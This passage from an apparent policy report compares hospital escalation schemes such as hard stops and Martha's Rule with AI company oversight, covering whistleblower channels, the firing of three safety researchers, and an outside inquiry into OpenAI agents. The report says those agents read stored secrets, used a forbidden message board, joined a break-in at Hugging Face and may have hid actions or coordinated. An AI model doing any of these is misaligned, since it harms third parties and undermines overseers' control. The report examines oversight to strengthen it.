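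The group with the block received 194 alerts. At the other group's rate, about 26 of them would have led to the desired response, but 111 did. So the block changed about 85 decisions and caused four known delays, or about one delay for every 21 changed decisions. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled. The researchers counted prescriptions and did not set out to measure this, and changing a prescription helps only if the original was wrong for that patient.

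Later evidence on prescribing alerts is mostly favourable, but it doesn't settle the question for hard stops. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patients' health also reported a benefit. The review mentions Strom's trial as an exception, along with a study in which infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics for heart surgery. However, most of the alerts reviewed only interrupted prescribers, who could read the warning and carry on.

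These harms arose because the blocked or discouraged treatment was sometimes necessary. A hard stop therefore makes most sense where waiting is nearly always safe. It would suit restarting a test after a security incident, as OpenAI did on 7 July, because a delay would lose little but time. A hard stop on an AI system that a hospital is using to treat patients could be as harmful as the block in Philadelphia.

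The condition for lifting a hard stop also has to require a real review without depending on one person. If an engineer can restart a test by ticking a box marked "reviewed", the stop delays the test by a few seconds but adds little safety. If only one manager can lift the stop, the test stays blocked whenever that manager is unavailable, such as overnight, and the company will soon want to remove the stop.

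### Alarm fatigue

Every design in this section can fail if it produces too many alerts. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully, or not at all, after many alerts that turn out not to matter. Flabouris and colleagues suspected alarm fatigue in Adelaide, where alterations and missing calls were common, particularly for less serious and more frequent triggers.

The figures are consistent with alert fatigue but do not prove it. Staff failed to make 78% of the required calls to a senior nurse, but only 40% of those to the emergency team. Calls to a senior nurse were required much more often, but they also concerned milder problems, so staff may have judged them less urgent. Flabouris and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the number of triggers and the number of missing calls, but the two would rise together even if staff always ignored the same share of alerts.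 Evidence of fatigue would be a rise in that share as the number of alerts increased.

Kaiser designed its programme to avoid the problem. Kaiser Permanente (2020) stresses that the remote nurses spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. Its alert threshold produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. On the two days when Flabouris and colleagues surveyed the wards in Adelaide, the charts produced about 47 triggers a day for the same number of patients, including about three for the emergency team. The comparison is rough because the systems count alerts differently. Still, a nurse can think carefully about one alert a day but not about 47.

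Kaiser's threshold kept alerts infrequent, but the software identified only 49% of the patients who went on to deteriorate, so the hospitals still depended on ward staff to notice the rest. Many of the alerts were also false in the narrow sense that the patient did not go on to deteriorate. A patient exactly at the threshold has only an 8% chance of deteriorating within 12 hours, although the nurse may still find something worth treating.

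Sending alerts directly to specialists puts them in front of people whose main job is to answer them. Specialists can still tire of alerts, but their fatigue is easier to detect, because a manager can check how often one small team closes alerts and how long it takes. Doing the same across every ward in a hospital is much harder.

### What this means for people who oversee AI

None of these studies tested compulsory triggers on people who oversee AI systems. Some of the hospitals used predictive software, but staff used it to monitor patients, and the software was not the source of the danger. A company with several research teams could run a fairer test by moving the teams to direct alerts one at a time, in random order. It could then compare how often and how quickly warnings reached someone with the power to stop a run, which it could measure without a large number of disasters.

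Until somebody does this, the earlier example of 10,000 agent runs gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The strict trigger flags seven of the ten dangerous runs and about 50 harmless ones. Suppose staff follow an escalation rule 30% of the time, a figure borrowed from MERIT, and are equally likely to pass on real and false alerts.

| Design | Dangerous runs a senior reviewer sees | Hours of senior review a week | Harmless runs stopped before review |
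|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that staff must escalate | 2 of 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Direct alert | 7 of 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Hard stop until review | 7 of 10 | 14 | 50 |

The direct alert catches five more dangerous runs than the rule but takes ten more hours of work. The hard stop catches no more than the direct alert, but it prevents the seven dangerous runs from doing further damage while they wait for review. It also delays harmless runs, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly reviewers respond. If each run waits half an hour for a reviewer and another 15 minutes for the review, the harmless runs lose about 38 hours in total. If they wait 12 hours until someone comes in the next morning, they lose 600 hours.

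In this example, the rule would work as well as the direct alert if staff followed it every time. The argument for direct alerts is that organisations have struggled to get staff to follow such rules consistently and often overestimate how well they do. The best evidence for direct alerts is still one large study that was not fully randomised, so a company should have moderate confidence in them, and more in the finding that a written rule is not enough.

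Speed is another reason to combine direct alerts with some form of stop. Kaiser's software gives about 12 hours' warning, which leaves time for a remote nurse, a hospital nurse and a doctor to consider the case in turn. OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets less than three hours after the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm is a compromise. A company could reserve an immediate hard stop for the few cases where half an hour is too long or where waiting does almost no harm, as with a restart.

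A company would still need a rule for warnings that only a person has noticed, such as the internal team's sighting in late May. Buist and colleagues' experience suggests that such a rule needs years of training staff and giving them feedback on the calls they failed to make. Staff also need to know whom to tell and to believe that speaking up will not damage their careers.

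## Setting up internal channels and protecting the people who use them

Most large employers have a channel for reporting theft or harassment. An AI company also needs one for employees who think a model is unsafe. That channel is harder to design because the people who took the risk may not have broken any rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies for such reports, so we can follow the same hypothetical concern through each company's process.

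Suppose an evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities finds that a new model has been released to a group of customers without the filter that usually screens conversations for requests for help with biological weapons. Her manager says these customers are trusted and don't need the filter, but she can find no record that anyone approved the exception. She reports her concern on Monday 2 November 2026.

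### The report at OpenAI

OpenAI's January 2026 Raising Concerns Policy distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking a law on AI safety or intentionally violating one of OpenAI's AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards and failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks.

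The evaluator could report the same facts as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. She is alleging misconduct if she writes that somebody knowingly broke a safety policy, and raising a safety concern if she writes that the filter is missing and customers could misuse the model. OpenAI handles the two kinds of report very differently.

The evaluator can report misconduct to her manager, Compliance, Human Resources, Legal, the security investigators or an anonymous reporting service called the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, in this case by 4 November. After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives any credible allegation to an investigation team. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved, works out whether anyone broke a rule and agrees on the outcome with an appropriate manager. Unless there are extenuating circumstances,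 the evaluator gets an update by 2 December. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may also tell the board's Audit Committee.

OpenAI would prefer an employee to discuss an AI safety concern with colleagues first, but she can take it to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts on the subject, who check whether the right people made the decision, or are making it, with enough information. The experts don't have to decide whether the model is safe. If they find that the right people are responsible and have the information they need, Compliance can end the review. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate".

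OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for completing it. Compliance will tell the evaluator when the review has ended, but OpenAI does not promise to give her reasons for the outcome. It warns that some employees may not be fully satisfied with the result. The policy has no appeal process comparable to the US nuclear regulator's formal dissent procedure, although the evaluator can still contact a government authority.

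The softer process can be reasonable when people disagree about a matter of judgement, as many safety decisions are. A company that investigated every such disagreement would treat colleagues as suspects for weighing the evidence differently. But whether anyone approved removing the filter is a question of fact. Under the softer process, compliance could learn that the product team had discussed the filter and close the matter without establishing who removed it or why.

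The evaluator would do best to report the problem under both headings. She should give the model, the date and the rule she thinks somebody broke, since OpenAI warns that it might be unable to investigate a vague report. She should also mention any law that may apply, because breaking a law on AI safety counts as misconduct even if it was unintentional.

### The report at Anthropic

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. According to its change log, Anthropic released an updated version of the reporting policy internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach.

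An informal inquiry would be enough if the evaluator only wanted to know whether trusted customers are exempt from the filter, but it would not start an investigation. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the duties to investigate and to inform the board apply to reports. An employee who has a worrying conversation but files no report could therefore wait for an answer, wrongly assuming that the company is investigating.

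Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a formal report can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. The policy sets no deadline in days and does not specify who may close a report, although handling reports is one of the officer's duties.

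Anthropic updates its board every quarter on reports of noncompliance, including those it did not substantiate, so whoever closes a report cannot keep it from the board. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. At OpenAI, by contrast, Compliance decides whether an AI safety concern goes to the board committee.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: formal report |
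|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| What they must do | Check for conflicts and investigate credible allegations | Check that the right people decided with enough information | Investigate, correct a confirmed breach and document the findings |
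| By when | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days | No deadline | "Promptly" |
| Who can close it | The investigator, with an appropriate manager | Compliance, with subject experts | Not specified |
| What the board learns | Audit Committee may hear of serious cases | Safety and Security Committee may hear "as appropriate" | Quarterly updates on all reports |

However, Anthropic's channel is narrower than OpenAI's. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed Anthropic's reporting policy and pointed out that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies.

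The missing filter probably falls within this scope, because Anthropic commits to maintaining filters against weapons requests. But Anthropic also allows exemptions for trusted users, so the answer would depend on whether these customers qualified. If the evaluator had instead reported a missed goal in Anthropic's published safety roadmap, the company could have replied that roadmap goals are not hard commitments. A channel for reporting breaches covers less whenever a company turns a commitment into a goal.

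Neither channel is fast enough for an emergency. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face 14 days after the alert of 27 June. A reporter who waited 30 days for an update, or three months for a board meeting, would have learned the outcome of the report after the damage was done. If the model without the filter is already available to customers, the evaluator should also contact someone on call who can switch it off.

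The policies seem to have changed little since these versions. OpenAI's website still had the January policy in July. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy again on 8 July, and it now has to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, whereas it previously shared them with all staff who had regular clearance. The others see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change to protect very sensitive information, but fewer people can now notice a problem by comparing the complete report with what they know.

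### Conflicts of interest

The person who receives a report may have made the decision it criticises. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, decides how to interpret the policy and receives reports of breaches. If the officer approved the model without the filter, the evaluator would be asking the officer to review their own decision.

When a report concerns the officer's conduct, Anthropic requires at least one recipient to be a board member. But the evaluator may not know that the officer approved the exception, so someone other than the officer should check who took part in the decision before anyone investigates.

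OpenAI checks for conflicts before it assigns a misconduct report, but its policy does not mention such a check for AI safety concerns. Compliance relies on subject experts for those, and the people who know most about a filter are often the ones who built it or agreed to launch without it. Compliance should still hear from them, because they may know of a good reason for the exception, but it should then ask somebody who had no part in the launch to judge that reason.

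### Anonymity

OpenAI lets staff use the Integrity Line without giving a name. Compliance can send questions through the service, and the reporter can answer them anonymously. This matters because a first report often omits something an investigator needs, and an ordinary anonymous letter leaves nobody to ask. OpenAI says it cannot see technical data that would identify the sender. AIWI found that Anthropic used NAVEX, an outside provider, for anonymous reports.

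The contents of an anonymous report can identify its author, whatever software is used to send it. If eight people worked on the evaluation and only two of them knew about the missing filter, an accurate report leaves two suspects. The manager in the invented case could identify the evaluator even more easily, because the evaluator had already complained to him. Anonymity is therefore less useful to people who first tried to settle the matter with colleagues, as OpenAI encourages them to do, than to people who have not yet spoken up.

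One remedy is for Compliance to request the records of several recent launches, including the one in question. This increases the number of people who could have made the report, and may show whether other launches had the same problem. It also takes longer, so it would be wrong for a problem that could cause harm the same day.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have been unusually open about these procedures. Meta and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and tell employees where to report misconduct. These codes cover matters such as bribery and harassment, but they don't specify who would review a disagreement about whether a model is safe enough to release.

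xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 briefly promised employees an anonymous way to report noncompliance and protection from retaliation. It did not go through the steps an investigator would follow.

These companies may have good unpublished internal procedures, but a job applicant or regulator can't check them for a missing deadline or an obvious conflict of interest. Publishing a procedure also doesn't show whether it works. Neither OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing how many reports it receives, and research on hotline volumes suggests that a low number can be a bad sign.

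### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update an employee who makes a report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

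These rules would help the evaluator at OpenAI considerably. If she used the anonymous channel and the law covered her report, OpenAI would have to send her monthly updates and tell its directors about the report. Neither requirement appears in the part of OpenAI's policy that covers AI safety concerns. The company may meet them through a separate procedure, but an employee who read only the policy would not know about them.

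SB 53 protects employees who report either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right.

The evaluator might find it easier to allege a breach of the Act, because she would not have to show that the missing filter might kill 50 people. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so removing the filter could break the law if her company promised it in its framework. She would have less to rely on if the framework were vague.

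The Act's main limitation is that it protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, but a billing engineer who happens to notice the missing filter probably does not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting that the company was breaking the law. Contractors and researchers at outside organisations do not seem to qualify as covered employees either.

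The law protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to a journalist or an independent safety group.

If a company punishes a covered employee, she must show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. Shifting the burden of proof helps employees, who rarely have access to the discussions that led to their dismissal.

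### What EU law adds

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers far more people. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, they include former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and people who help someone make a report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

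If the evaluator worked in Dublin, her company would have to acknowledge her report by 9 November. It could take until February to give her feedback, which is much slower than OpenAI's own target for misconduct reports but better than no deadline.

The directive protects reports about breaches of EU law rather than about danger in general. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Since the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the evaluator could argue that removing the filter breached that duty.

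European law can also protect someone who goes public. The main situations listed in OpenAI's appendix include when the company or an authority did not take appropriate action in time, when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, and when the person reasonably believes that the authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone might destroy evidence. Someone who goes to the press in other situations may not be protected.

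Employers bear a heavier burden of proof than in California. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court presumes that the employer retaliated. She does not first have to show that the report contributed to the harm.

### The proposed federal law in the United States

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they fit poorly in an industry where a dangerous decision may be legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a 2024 open letter, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

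Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill the gap. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

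In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

Another proposal, a draft bill that two House members released in June, would add federal whistleblower protections but also override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The override could affect the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that California's SB 53 requires.

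The table shows whom each law would cover if the person had reasonable grounds for a report within its scope.

| Person who reports the missing filter | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator responsible for severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee with an unrelated job | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Independent contractor | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Former employee | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

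### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined it. Wang was a programme manager.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI came to fire three researchers. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who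 then worked at Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said the company generally keeps employment matters private, and gave no details of the violations.

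The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Each of them gives a different account of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
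- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt, but says that he removed company secrets first and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share what it contained.

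OpenAI disputes parts of these accounts. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the e-mail was not itself the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

Several facts support OpenAI's version. Companies have good reason to protect their model designs, and even Anthropic, which agreed to give METR broad access, told its staff not to share model architectures. Disappearing messages make it hard to check whether someone shared a secret. OpenAI had also tolerated much criticism from these researchers. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI named him to the team working with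 METR after he complained that METR might get too little access.

Other facts support the researchers. OpenAI has not published any example of confidential information that any of them disclosed. It dismissed three outspoken critics on the same day without giving them written reasons they could answer. Korbak's explanation for the disappearing messages is also plausible, since many people in the industry use them as a security precaution.

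The public evidence is not enough to tell which side is right, and both may be partly right. A company can find a real violation and punish it more harshly because the employee has been troublesome. This is hard to detect because every document in the file may be about the violation.

A court would examine the question more closely than the press can, but SB 53 might protect the researchers only in part. It could cover warnings they gave their superiors, if they reasonably believed that losing the ability to monitor models created a catastrophic risk. It would not cover conversations with METR or Redwood Research, because neither organisation is on the law's list of protected recipients.

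OpenAI's policy has the same gap. It protects staff who go to government authorities, but its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and using unapproved communication channels. An employee who works with outside evaluators could therefore have a proper reason for a conversation and still break a rule by using the wrong app. Access agreements can settle what an evaluator such as METR may see, but the company's staff also need to know what they may discuss.

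In a letter to OpenAI's leaders on 8 October, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which also covered outside auditors and the ability to monitor models. Publishing these rules would be inexpensive and would help even if OpenAI was entirely justified in dismissing the three.

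### The effect on colleagues

The researchers say that their dismissals frightened other employees. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. In the letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers make a similar claim and blame both the dismissals and the company's statements about them.

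This is the only direct evidence of fear so far, and it comes second-hand from people in a dispute with the company. Fear is also what one would expect, since some nurses put off calling for help because they feared criticism, and losing a job is far worse. Mowshowitz noted that current OpenAI employees had not commented publicly, but they may have kept quiet out of fear, on legal advice or because they agreed with the decision. OpenAI maintains that spirited and critical debate about safety takes place there every day.

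Earlier disputes may add to the effect. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. They also describe the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. Anthropic now commits not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

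Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the case on 29 October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed others for raising concerns.

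A general promise of this kind would be hard to enforce, since OpenAI already forbids retaliation and says none took place. An independent check before the dismissal would protect employees better. If an employee had raised a safety concern in the past year, the company could ask a board member or outside lawyer to examine the evidence and compare the proposed punishment with earlier cases. The reviewer would need to see confidential material but would not have to publish it. If the company suspected a leak, it could still remove the employee's access immediately and decide on dismissal after the review.

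The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but this has not happened. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, allowing them to assess its models from inside the company. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

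## Letting outsiders call for a review

An outside evaluator who finds a danger at an AI company usually depends on the company's goodwill to get senior staff to look at it. Relatives of hospital patients have long had the same problem. They know how the patient normally looks and behaves, so they may notice a change before staff do, but often they could only repeat their worry to the people who had already discounted it. Hospitals in England now let relatives take their concerns to someone outside the ward's staff.

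### Martha's Rule

In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills fell off her bicycle and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis in King's College Hospital in London and died. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, campaigned for a right to an urgent second look, and the health service began to introduce it in 2024.

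NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* sets out the three parts of Martha's Rule. Staff must ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answer in a structured way. Staff who think nobody is responding to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a review at any time. Patients, relatives and carers can do the same, and the hospital has to advertise how.

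The calls go to a critical-care outreach team, according to the BBC's *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success*. These specialists work across the hospital and had no part in the ward's decision. They must review the patient but may conclude that the ward was right, so the rule lets outsiders get a review from someone new without giving them power over the treatment.

### What the callers found

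Between September 2024 and March 2026, hospitals recorded 13,481 calls. About a third concerned acute deterioration, meaning that the patient was quickly getting worse.

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 (20%) |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 (32%) |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to what NHS England classes as a transfer of care and 1,930 to another change in treatment. In the remaining 1,832, the reviewers gave advice but changed nothing. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* gives slightly earlier figures. By February 2026 there had been 12,301 calls, of which 4,047 helped to identify acute deterioration. Those 4,047 calls led to changes in treatment for 2,310 patients, including 524 "potentially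 life-saving" transfers.

Calls from staff were twice as likely as calls from relatives to be right about deterioration. But relatives made so many more calls that they accounted for 65% of those about deteriorating patients. A hospital that took calls only from staff would have missed most of these warnings.

Staff used the helpline even though they could already ask a senior colleague for help. Martha's parents think the staff calls are clear evidence that hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' dislike of being challenged affect hospital care every day. Their view fits the research on why nurses hesitate to call, although the figures don't include callers' reasons.

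Many of the calls were about patients whose early warning scores looked acceptable. From June 2025, hospitals also reported whether the last score before the call would have required escalation. They had a score for 2,255 calls about acute deterioration, and in 1,816 of these (81%) it was too low to require escalation. Even so, 254 of those calls led to a transfer and 994 to another change in treatment. Some of those scores may have been out of date, but hospitals found much the same pattern when they scored patients again at the time of the review.

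In the other 439 calls, the score should already have brought someone to the bedside. Staff may have overlooked the score or escalated the case without satisfying the family. About four in five of these calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment, so the helpline also served as a check on the compulsory trigger.

The daily question reached some patients who might never have phoned. Staff had asked it in 1,854 of the 2,386 cases of acute deterioration recorded from June 2025, and the answer prompted 448 of the calls. Doctors transferred the patient or changed the treatment in 80% of those calls. NHS England warns against using any of these figures to compare methods of escalation, because hospitals collected them to manage the programme, not for a study.

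### Why the figures do not show how many lives were saved

A patient's transfer to intensive care after a call doesn't prove that the call saved their life. Ward staff might have moved the patient an hour later anyway, and some patients would have survived on the ward or died in intensive care. To count the lives saved, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar patients without the rule.

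Any estimate of the lives saved depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested. If half of the 574 patients would have been transferred in time anyway, and the transfer cut the risk of death by ten percentage points for the rest, the transfers saved about 29 lives. If nine in ten would have been transferred in time anyway and the reduction was five points, they saved about three.

"Potentially life-saving" is also generous for some transfers. The 574 include 203 referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward, and 78 that hospitals recorded only as "other". Hospitals recorded 200 moves to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, which provides care one level below intensive care.

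On the other hand, counting calls could miss much of the benefit. A doctor who knows that a family can call in another team may take their worry more seriously. If so, the rule would also help patients whose relatives never call.

Hospitals at 147 sites were using the rule by September 2024, and the others began reporting only in August 2025. Comparing the two groups over that period of almost a year could mislead, because the first hospitals had volunteered, and hospitals that volunteer to let families challenge their doctors are probably unusual in other ways. Drawing lots for the starting dates would have cost little and made the effect much easier to measure. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds medical research in England, plans a national evaluation that will examine outcomes.

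An interim evaluation looked closely at three of the first hospitals. Patients, families and staff felt the rule gave them a stronger voice, but hospitals needed to get better at telling patients what staff had done in response to a call.

The evaluators also commissioned a survey of 2,047 members of the public in September 2025. Only 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and 83% of those knew about it from the news. People with a higher education were four times as likely to know of it as others. Hospital patients may be better informed than the public, since they can see the posters, but someone who reads little English or has dementia may not be able to use them. The evaluators also worried about isolated patients and young people without a guardian, and none of the 323 recorded calls about deteriorating children came from the child.

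### Ryan's Rule and Condition Help

England was late to adopt this idea. Queensland introduced Ryan's Rule in 2013, after Ryan Saunders, who was almost three, died in 2007 of a streptococcal infection that staff had not diagnosed. His parents felt that staff had not acted on their concerns. In the United States, UPMC Shadyside, a Pittsburgh hospital, began a scheme called Condition Help in 2005 with Sorrel King, whose 18-month-old daughter Josie had died at another hospital in 2001 after a series of errors in her care.

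The schemes differ mainly in how many people a worried relative must speak to before asking for a review. Under Ryan's Rule, the relative first speaks to a nurse or doctor, and then to the nurse in charge. If neither conversation helps, the relative calls a statewide health line and asks for a review, which a nurse or doctor carries out. Under Condition Help, the relative calls an internal hospital number and a team comes to the bedside. Martha's Rule falls between the two. It is meant for people who feel that ward staff are not responding, but it doesn't require a fixed series of conversations.

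Queensland's steps probably settle many worries before anyone needs a review. But they take time, and a frightened parent may find it hard to tell the nurse in charge that her staff have made a mistake. The statewide line lets someone outside the hospital know about the request, so ward staff can't quietly lose it.

The number of calls doesn't indicate which design is best. A hospital with few calls may have attentive staff, or its patients may not know they can call. To compare the designs, researchers would need to know how many deteriorating patients each one missed, which call records can't show.

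### The six-day investigation at OpenAI

Outside observers of AI have no equivalent of a ward telephone for requesting a review. The evaluators with the best view work at a company's invitation and on its terms. In June 2026, for instance, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a forbidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

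OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour.

The dates included the on-call decision of 27 June and the security incident of 5 July, but all seven questions were about the agents rather than the staff. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The outsiders therefore could not examine how OpenAI had lost its early warnings.

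The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised doubts about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The extra visits substantially changed the report. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing them, but the investigators had no right to require them.

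The outside investigators also had less access than METR had asked for in general. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that such investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In this case, they spoke to nine researchers in some depth but could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

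OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. They also say, apart from the redactions they pointed out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

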